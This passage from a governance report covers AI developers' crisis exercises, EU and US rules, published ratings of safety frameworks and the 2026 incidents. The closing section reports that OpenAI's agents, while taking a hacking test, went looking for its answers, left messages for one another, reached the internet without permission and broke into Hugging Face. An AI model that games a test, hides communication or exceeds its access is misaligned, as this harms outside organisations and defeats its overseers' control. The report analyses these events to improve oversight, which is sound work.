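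The level of the emails and the mismatch together explained only about 4% of the variation in results, less than differences between teams did. The mismatch measure is also rough, because it counts tasks with no emails as the worst mismatch, although most of them were simple jobs that didn't call for an email. A statistical model that used the text of the emails and the record of what teams did predicted results much better. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it would pick out the completed one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it gives organisers less idea of what to change.

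The most useful idea for a developer is the mismatch. A manager who has to decide whether to call the health authority, but asks for another report instead, is gathering information when the task requires a judgement. Borchers and colleagues recommend helping teams to think at the right level instead of making the injects more complicated. A facilitator could do that by asking, "What would you decide if no more information came?" It is uncertain whether this would help executives at an AI company, since the study involved mostly students and can't show that the mismatch caused the failures.

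An exercise can also become a formality. The company uses a familiar scenario, senior people send their deputies, everybody passes, and the review repeats last year's recommendations. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the organisers want the day to go well and no executive wants to fail in front of the board.

An exercise that has become a ritual still has some use, because participants learn one another's names and telephone numbers. But it can do more harm than no exercise if directors read "exercise completed" and approve a launch they would otherwise have questioned. The complaint that exercises become rituals is a good reason to distrust a bare count of them, including any count a developer publishes. It is a weaker reason to stop holding them, because a company can check its own exercises by tracking how often participants missed a pass mark, how many agreed changes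 it finished, and how many findings recurred the following year. If nobody has missed a pass mark in three years, the exercises are probably too easy.

The company can also change who writes the scenario. The reviewers who read questionable requests would be a good choice, since they know which of their warnings managers ignore.

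## What laws, codes and voluntary agreements require

The main AI laws and codes in Europe and the United States don't appear to require developers to hold crisis exercises or run reverse stress tests, so a company that gave its reviewers this job would be doing so by choice. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it requires scenarios and clear owners for each part of risk management. The American laws mostly require a published plan and fast incident reports.

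### Scenarios in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the same obligations.

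A signatory first lists the systemic risks its model could create. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", but can decide how many to develop and how detailed to make them.

The Code defines such a scenario as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. The biology company could comply by describing a terrorist who words his requests as routine laboratory work, without mentioning that managers had lent the reviewers to the launch team that week. The Code's long list of risk sources includes weak security and too little human oversight of the model, but not pressure on managers. Elsewhere, the Code lists senior managers as a possible "insider threat", but that term covers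 hostile acts and accidental leaks, not a manager's decision to shorten tests to meet a launch date.

Signatories then build on the scenarios to model each risk by specifying the pathways through which it could happen. They also estimate its probability and severity, which they can express in words such as "moderate". The Code doesn't specify whether to trace the pathways forward from the model or backward from the harm, so either an event tree or a fault tree could qualify.

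The Code could come to require backward analysis without being amended. Signatories must use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and governance, beyond best practice. If specialists came to regard backward analysis as state of the art, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, could argue that signatories had to use it.

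### Conditions that would undo a safety case

The rules on the Model Report come closest to requiring a reverse stress test. A signatory normally sends this report to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. To write the list, staff have to suppose that the justification has failed and ask what could have caused the failure.

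Suppose the biology company's justification depends on reviewers reading every request that the filter holds back. One condition under which the justification would fail is that the filter holds back more requests than the team can read. The price war would meet that condition on its first day, giving the company reason to update its report and reassess the risk.

A company could produce this list and still miss what a reverse stress test is meant to find. It can list each condition separately, without considering which might occur together or share a cause such as launch pressure. It also does not have to estimate how likely each condition is.

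Two other provisions could bring management's actions into the analysis. When a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". That would include a duty manager turning the biology features back on for a sales demonstration before the engineers have fixed the filter. Signatories must also review their safety framework at least once a year after a model goes on sale, and record any times they didn't follow it and why. If managers had cut three weeks of tests to four days, the company should disclose it in this review. But the review covers past breaches, and the company's own staff can write it.

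### Owners and deadlines

The Code is much more specific about who is responsible. It divides responsibility into four tasks: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and checking that the arrangement is adequate. A signatory normally satisfies the requirement if it gives these tasks, respectively, to a board committee, the executives who run research or products, an executive such as a chief risk officer with no research or product duties, and a head of internal audit or similar. This structure is close to the three lines model with a board committee above it. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

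Someone must therefore be responsible for responding to serious incidents, but the Code doesn't require developers to run exercises. It does require some security testing, including frequent red teaming as appropriate. This would show whether an intruder could get to the model's weights, but it wouldn't test whether anyone could contact the chief executive during an incident.

The deadlines for reporting incidents give a company something to rehearse. They run from the moment it becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely suspicion of a link is enough:

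| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

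That analysis works backward, but only from a harm that has already occurred. It focuses on the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and the safeguards that failed. It could include a manager's decision if the company chose to trace the chain of events that far.

The deadlines might not apply to the Friday-night exercise, in which an account at a university laboratory received detailed answers about a pathogen. Nobody had yet been hurt, so the event would probably count as a near miss, and the AI Office might learn of it only later, through an updated Model Report. The Code would not require a company to call the authorities that night, when a warning would be most useful.

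### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Several signatories probably have no model capable enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply to them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies are writing scenarios.

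The Commission's enforcement power comes from the Act, so it covers Meta too. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

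The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the date at 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent testing of models and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

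On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said investigations might follow.

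Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to incidents like these, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have used these powers to fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret phrases such as "appropriate systemic risk scenarios".

Three civil society groups argue in an open letter that the EU should build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This concern applies strongly to scenarios, because an official who reads a well-written one can't tell whether the people who know the company's weaknesses helped to write it.

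### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large frontier developers must publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

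SB 53 requires the framework to cover incident response and internal governance, but lets the developer decide what both look like. A developer could assess catastrophic risk by writing scenarios, or only by running model evaluations. The law therefore mainly requires developers to have a plan and follow it. An analysis by the California Legislature also describes stronger protection for employees who report violations, which could help a reviewer whose manager suppresses her warnings.

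If a company large enough for SB 53 to apply wrote an annual drill into its framework, it could face a civil penalty for skipping the drill. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the drill out of the framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A 2026 amendment brought the act close to California's law. It also replaced computing power with revenue as the test of who counts as a large frontier developer, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

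Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires a published framework, and it contains no evident requirement for scenarios, backward analysis or exercises. It gives developers less time to report once they conclude that something reportable has happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* compares New York's 72-hour limit with California's 15 days.

According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, the report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Most companies could write that in an hour. Deciding over a weekend that the event qualifies is harder, because the engineer who understands the fault and the lawyer who understands the law have to reach each other. A tabletop exercise would quickly show whether they could.

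A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so the office will have colleagues familiar with stress testing. The office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, so the 72-hour limit may not last if Congress or a federal agency sets a different one.

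Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could allow an outsider to check whether a company did what it promised, a check the other two states lack. How much this helps with scenario exercises depends on the audit standard. If auditors assess a company against its own framework and that framework doesn't mention exercises, they will have none to inspect.

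### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

A structure with these parts could run scenarios well. The board committee could choose the failure to examine, for example, and the auditor could check whether the company made the changes it agreed to. The accord isn't known to require either task. It is also voluntary, so a company that abandoned its committee would suffer embarrassment at most. Its main advantage over the EU Code is that Meta has signed it.

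### What UK banks have to do

None of these instruments has an equivalent of the UK rule that a bank must "test its business plan to failure". The bank must start from failure and work out what could cause it, so it can't comply by showing that it would survive an adverse scenario.

A dash in this table means that there is no known requirement:

| Instrument | Scenarios | Backward analysis | Crisis exercises | Clear owner | Plan | Outside check |
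|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary, but linked to a binding law) | For each systemic risk | Partly, through the conditions that would undo the safety case | – | Yes | Safety framework | Independent testing of models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | – | – | – | – | Safety framework | – |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | – | – | – | – | Safety framework | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | – | – | – | Annual audit from 2028 |
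| White House Accord (voluntary) | – | – | – | Board committee | Internal controls | External auditor |
| UK bank rule | Yes | Yes | – | Senior management or governing body | Action if the risk is too high | Bank supervisor |

A legislator copying the bank rule could start from the Code's list of conditions. The new rule might require a developer to run scenario analyses that test its safety case to failure, including failures caused by its own management. It would also need the bank rule's duty to act, since a developer could otherwise report its weaknesses accurately every year without fixing them.

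### Whether exercises should be mandatory

The bank rule doesn't require crisis exercises either, so it isn't a precedent for making AI developers hold them. The first argument for a requirement is that it could make developers' results comparable. If one developer withdraws a model in 40 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon and another takes three hours at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, nobody can tell which is better prepared, because they ran different tests. A regulator could give both the same scenario at the same hour, much as the FSA measured UK banks against a stress it had defined.

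A regulator could also come back the following year and ask what had changed. Companies that choose their own exercises can fail to act on the findings, especially when a launch is due. A company that interrupts its work for a drill also loses time to its rivals, unless they all have to do it.

Tabletop exercises take little staff time, so the burden is a weak argument against requiring them. A two-hour exercise for six people takes 12 person-hours, plus the organisers' preparation, whereas the Code suggests giving teams at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. A live drill takes more resources and can harm customers such as the biology company's hospital laboratories, so a law that required live drills would need to let companies limit them.

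A more serious objection is that companies may treat the exercise as box-ticking. If a regulator punishes companies for failing, they will ask for easy scenarios and send their best people. If it only requires "an exercise", they can repeat last year's. A regulator could avoid some of this by writing part of the scenario itself and penalising only companies that don't fix the problems they find. The FSA likewise didn't tie capital requirements directly to reverse stress tests.

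Companies also have good reason to worry about who reads the results, because a document explaining how one customer could get past all four of the biology company's barriers would help that customer do it. Under the Code, the AI Office already receives comparable material in the full Model Report, and companies can remove sensitive details from the public summary. But if a regulator collected such documents from every developer, many attackers would want to steal them. Officials could reduce that danger by reading the scenarios at each company's offices and keeping only a record of the weaknesses the company had agreed to fix.

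The strongest case is for a narrow duty on large developers to rehearse, once a year and outside office hours, what the law already expects of them in a real incident: deciding whether it is reportable, filing the report on time and reaching someone who can withdraw the model. An inspector could check this by timing each step. Reverse stress tests of management are harder to mandate, because an inspector would have to judge whether the company had imagined its own failures honestly, and regulators have little experience of judging AI developers in this way.

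## What published frameworks and company surveys show about current practice

Without inspectors, outsiders learn about a developer's preparations mainly from the developer itself, through the commitments in its safety framework and its answers to questions. SaferAI has studied the frameworks in detail, and the Future of Life Institute surveys the companies and reads what they publish. Neither has published an account of observing a company's response to a simulated crisis.

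### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. They published all 780 scores, each with the framework wording it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare reference and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with four levels in between. A commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored how the companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance count equally towards the total.

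The researchers considered only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework commits a company to continuing a practice, while a research paper may describe something the company tried once. As a result, a company that runs an excellent crisis exercise every month but leaves it out of its framework gets no credit.

| Developer | Overall | Risk modelling | Search for unknown risks | Risk governance |
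|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 0% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 18% | 0% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 15% | 7% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 41% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 13% | 0% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 5% | 0% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 10% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 31% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 7% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
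| Best mark on every criterion, combined | 51% | 49% | 10% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from SaferAI's own proposal, by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational. A developer that disagreed with the proposal would score badly even if it were careful.

The last row is a fairer test because it shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a developer has little excuse for lacking a risk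 committee or an internal auditor.

Small differences in the table mean little because the study's text and appendix disagree by a few points in places. For example, G42's governance score appears as both 38% and 42%. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Company frameworks look better when they are judged only by which elements they contain. METR lists accountability, meaning companies' plans for internal and external oversight, among the common elements of frontier safety policies. SaferAI's assessment is less favorable because it scores how firmly and specifically each company commits to that oversight.

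### Scenarios and unknown risks

Risk modelling is the part of the study closest to scenario analysis. It has three components: whether the company models all its risks and publishes the results (40% of the mark), how well it defines its method (40%), and whether outsiders validate the models (20%). Meta and xAI did best, for different reasons:

- Meta: 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 39% + 0.2 × 25% = 41%
- xAI: 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 31%

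Meta explained its outcomes-led method. xAI published a more detailed scenario, which divides the use of AI to design a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, but said almost nothing about how it develops such scenarios. An outsider therefore can't tell whether xAI considered many scenarios before choosing this one or used the first one it thought of.

None of the twelve companies did much to connect its scenarios with its tests. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to update risk models when red teamers find something new, and no company scored above 10%. Without such a commitment, a red teamer at the biology company might discover that customers can disguise dangerous requests as routine work, while the scenario team keeps assuming that the filter will catch them.

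The scores for unknown risks are even lower. Here Stelling and colleagues looked for open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers that nobody has listed. Amazon and G42 indicated that their red teams might find new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for emerging ones, but no company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI once did, in an early version of its framework that included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk. OpenAI also acknowledged there that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

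Meta's 0% is misleading, however. On a separate criterion about finding new risks after release, Meta scored 50% for its periodic workshops on possible threats and 75% for its plans to add what it learns, including new areas of risk, to its risk models. But its process started only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that helped with one dangerous step might not have triggered it.

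### Drills and risk officers

NVIDIA made the clearest commitment to crisis exercises, promising "regular safety drills" to check its emergency response plans, and scored 75% for escalation procedures as a result. Anthropic scored 50% for committing to develop incident procedures, including pausing training and restricting access to a model. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less.

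NVIDIA's promise doesn't show how often it holds drills, what they involve or whether it has held one yet. NVIDIA is also better known for chips than for frontier models. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Those five could learn from the others, but companies with less dangerous models can also promise more because they are less likely to have to keep their promises.

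The frameworks that mention stress testing apply it to safeguards. Anthropic committed to stress-test its safeguards against misuse, and Meta committed to the same for models it wasn't considering for outside release. OpenAI said it would arrange third-party stress tests if it judged them necessary and good testers were available. None of these tests would show what a company does if its managers ignore the results.

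In governance, different companies have different pieces of the structure that a reverse stress test would need:

- **Risk officer.** Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models. Because the officer makes these decisions, Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the post belongs to the first line or the second.
- **Risk committee of managers.** Only G42 clearly has one.
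- **Board committee.** OpenAI and Naver describe a board-level body that can make or reverse decisions.
- **Internal audit.** Microsoft goes furthest, but it's unclear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the rules. Seven companies don't mention internal audit at all.
- **Outside audit.** G42 commits to one every year. Anthropic committed to one about every year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

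Anthropic's limit on the scope of the audit would matter in a scenario exercise, because an auditor could confirm that the company held the workshop and filed the report but would not have to check whether the scenarios covered anything besides the filter.

The scores measure only whether a company describes these bodies, not whether they work. The biology company would have scored well for its four barriers, even though pressure to launch could defeat them all. A company may also ignore its own framework. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

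### Frameworks that have changed since

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* reported an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings in July 2025, also based on 65 criteria. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let the researchers compare versions.

Some of the changes would make a crisis harder to rehearse. Google DeepMind's section on governance had named three internal councils, but the revised text refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", so someone planning an exercise from the published document would no longer know whom to invite. xAI had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but later wrote only that it "may" do so. Either company may have left its internal procedures unchanged. Neither published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something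 or wanted more discretion.

Many of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic released a substantially new version of its framework on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally but, unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, explained its reasons at length. Meta and Google DeepMind have also issued new versions, so at least three of the five highest-scoring companies have replaced the documents that were scored. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the scores given here are best read as a record of companies' commitments in 2025.

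### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

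Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with A+ as 4.3, and averaged them. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and used 35 indicators and eight experts.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
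|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+, then B- | B-, then B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ both times | C+, then C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+, then C | C- both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+, then C- | D, then D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- both times | D, then F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F, then D- | D+, then D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+, then D | D, then F |
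| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F both times | D, then F |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | F |

The changes for the top three companies are too small to interpret. Two experts left the panel between editions and one joined, which could easily move an average by a few hundredths of a point. xAI's fall is large enough to take more seriously, but this was the first time it did not return the survey, so the experts had less information about it.

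The grades cover many things that have little to do with crisis planning, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled.

The Index also isn't an independent check on SaferAI's study. The institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. The conclusion in both that oversight is weak is therefore based partly on the same quotations.

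### Five questions about emergencies

One survey question bears directly on crisis exercises. It asks which of five elements of emergency response a company has in place, and lets it tick as many as apply, choose "none of the above" or write its own answer. Z.ai ticked all five, and OpenAI wrote a description instead:

| What the survey asked about | Z.ai | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, successfully tested in the past year | Ticked | Can do this rapidly, and did so in 2025 |
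| Restricting particular abilities worldwide, such as web browsing, successfully tested in the past year | Ticked | Can restrict the use of tools and other functions |
| At least one full live drill or simulation in the past year | Ticked | No mention |
| A written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Ticked | Formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call |
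| Round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biology | Ticked | No mention |

Anthropic ticked no boxes and referred the institute to Anthropic's safety framework, a separate compliance framework and its transparency web page. The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

The strongest evidence for any of the five comes from OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update in 2025 made the model too flattering. The incident shows that the mechanism works, but going back helps only if the earlier version is safe. At the biology company, last month's model might contain just as much knowledge about pathogens as this month's, and the company would then have to withdraw both. The survey doesn't cover whether a developer could do so.

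Z.ai's ticks are harder to interpret because the third option covers a "drill/simulation", so the company may have withdrawn a real model or only talked through a simulated crisis. The institute can't verify companies' claims and assumes they are true. Its experts credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, but the company has no published safety framework and got an F for governance. It may be better at reacting to an emergency than at deciding whether to release a model.

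The biology company could truthfully tick all five boxes and still fail the Friday-night exercise. It might have taken 11 hours to return to an old model on a quiet Tuesday, and its named commander might be the chief executive, who is on a plane that night. The institute would learn little from the answers unless it also asked when each test took place, how long it took, who gave the order and what went wrong.

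The companies were also asked whether they have a written policy on notifying outside authorities when tests find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, even if they won't release it. OpenAI answered that it has none. Z.ai said it must promptly tell a regulator. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where that would help safety. In the biology company's exercise, participants in OpenAI's position would have to decide during the crisis whether to notify any authorities.

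### How much silence reveals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta may have held drills despite their unticked boxes. OpenAI, for one, took part in the US government's tabletop exercise in 2024. An unticked box is stronger evidence that a company held no drill if companies that hold drills usually disclose them.

Suppose half of all developers held a drill last year and none would falsely claim to have held one. If 90% of those that held a drill would tick the survey box for it, a developer that leaves the box empty has about a 9% chance of having held one. If only 40% would tick it, perhaps because lawyers prefer them to say little, the chance is 37.5%. An empty box is much weaker evidence against a drill in the second case.

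By this reasoning, OpenAI's silence about drills is the most informative. It wrote several paragraphs about its emergency response and even mentioned an incident that embarrassed it, so it would probably have mentioned a recent drill. Anthropic only pointed to other documents. Google DeepMind and Meta answered other parts of the survey but not this one, which may mean that they had nothing to report, didn't want to disclose what they had done, or skipped the question.

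An omission from a framework is even weaker evidence, because a company writing its framework isn't asked whether it held a drill, whereas a survey asks every company the same question. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments for the sake of their reputation. A rater can therefore overestimate a company because its framework is well written, and underestimate one that is well prepared but describes its preparations poorly.

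### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, management can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews a model's risks. The Index's experts want OpenAI to remove this power. But under the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, a committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision. Whether it would do so in time depends on how quickly its members learn of the disagreement. A tabletop exercise could test this by having management overrule the group on a Friday evening and seeing when the committee hears about it.

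The experts couldn't determine which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind nevertheless told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, while OpenAI described its own as still in progress. Both answers may be accurate. A company can fully implement its framework without naming anyone who can overrule the chief executive if the framework doesn't require it.

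The experts criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over deployment decisions. They found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI, and concluded that its capability thresholds are effectively non-binding. If the biology company had thresholds like these, a test could show that its model was too dangerous to sell, and nobody would be responsible for acting on the result.

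Staff may also not speak up before a release. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating whistleblowers' reports. The experts also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts public criticism of the company. Employees who have seen this may leave their managers out of any scenario they write.

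The experts also pointed to risks that arise before release. According to OpenAI, outside testers finished their work only after some period of broad use within the company. A scenario exercise that began on launch day would miss anything that went wrong during that time, so it would need to start earlier, when hundreds of employees already use the model but outside testers have not finished checking it.

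### Proposals compared with the public evidence

For most of the proposed practices, the public evidence is a company's promise or its own report. The evidence is strongest for practices that involve a model or its safeguards, and there is almost none for practices in which a company examines its own management. The table gives the best evidence for each practice, including commitments that companies may have since revised.

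| Proposed practice | Best public evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis of the company's own plans and market | None known | – |
| Scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe | Meta and xAI have published some | Published analysis |
| Reverse stress test | None known, though Meta works back from catastrophes to a model's abilities | Published method |
| Probability and severity estimates for each scenario | None in the twelve frameworks | – |
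| Scenarios of governance breakdown | None known | – |
| Stress tests of safeguards | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, with conditions at the last two | Promise |
| Search for unknown risks | Meta's periodic workshops | Promise |
| Executive responsible for risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Company's description |
| Board committee with power over releases | OpenAI and Naver | Company's description |
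| Internal audit of risk management | Microsoft, with unclear scope | Promise |
| Outside audit of the framework | G42, and Anthropic for procedures only | Promise |
| Tabletop exercise | OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services joined a US government exercise in 2024 | Public record of attendance |
| Live drill | Z.ai reports a drill or simulation in the past year, and NVIDIA promises regular drills | Unverified report and promise |
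| Ability to return to an earlier model | OpenAI did so in 2025 | Use in a real incident |
| Emergency plan with named people | Z.ai reports one, and OpenAI describes response leads and staff on call | Unverified reports |
| Round-the-clock government contacts | Z.ai | Unverified report |

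## What the incidents of 2026 showed about preparedness

In 2026, three sets of incidents tested some of these arrangements without warning. In each, AI agents that a developer was training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Neither of the two developers involved had intended this. To respond well, the developer had to notice what its agents were doing, alert someone who could stop them, and warn the affected organisations.

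| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer discovers its role | 20 July | 11 or 12 August | 24 July |
| Containment | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI from 20 July | The agency takes the portal offline on 15 September | Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations on 23 July |
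| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by Australia's prime minister | 30 July |
| Time from event to discovery | 9 days from the start of the attack | 54 or 55 days | About three months for the earliest |
| Time from discovery to notice | Same day | 29 or 30 days | 3 days |

OpenAI's longest delay was in giving notice. It told Hugging Face about its role on the day it found the connection, but took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. Anthropic took longer to detect its breaches than to report them. It missed the earliest for about three months, but gave notice within three days of finding them.

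### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production systems earlier that week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

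OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and had gone looking for the answers.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described three earlier occasions when staff had noticed that something was wrong:

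| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security alarm went off, and responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
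| 5 July | An internal service had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing since May, the attack probably wouldn't have happened.

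The alarm on 27 June worked, and the responders correctly identified its source. The failure was the decision to let the test continue, and tabletop exercises can examine how staff make that kind of decision. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain why the staff thought the test could continue, or whether they had the authority to stop it.

The other problem was that different people knew different parts of the story. One team saw the messages in May and responders saw them again in June, but in July the leaders didn't understand why the messages mattered. At the biology company, the engineer's finding similarly got lost on its way to the board.

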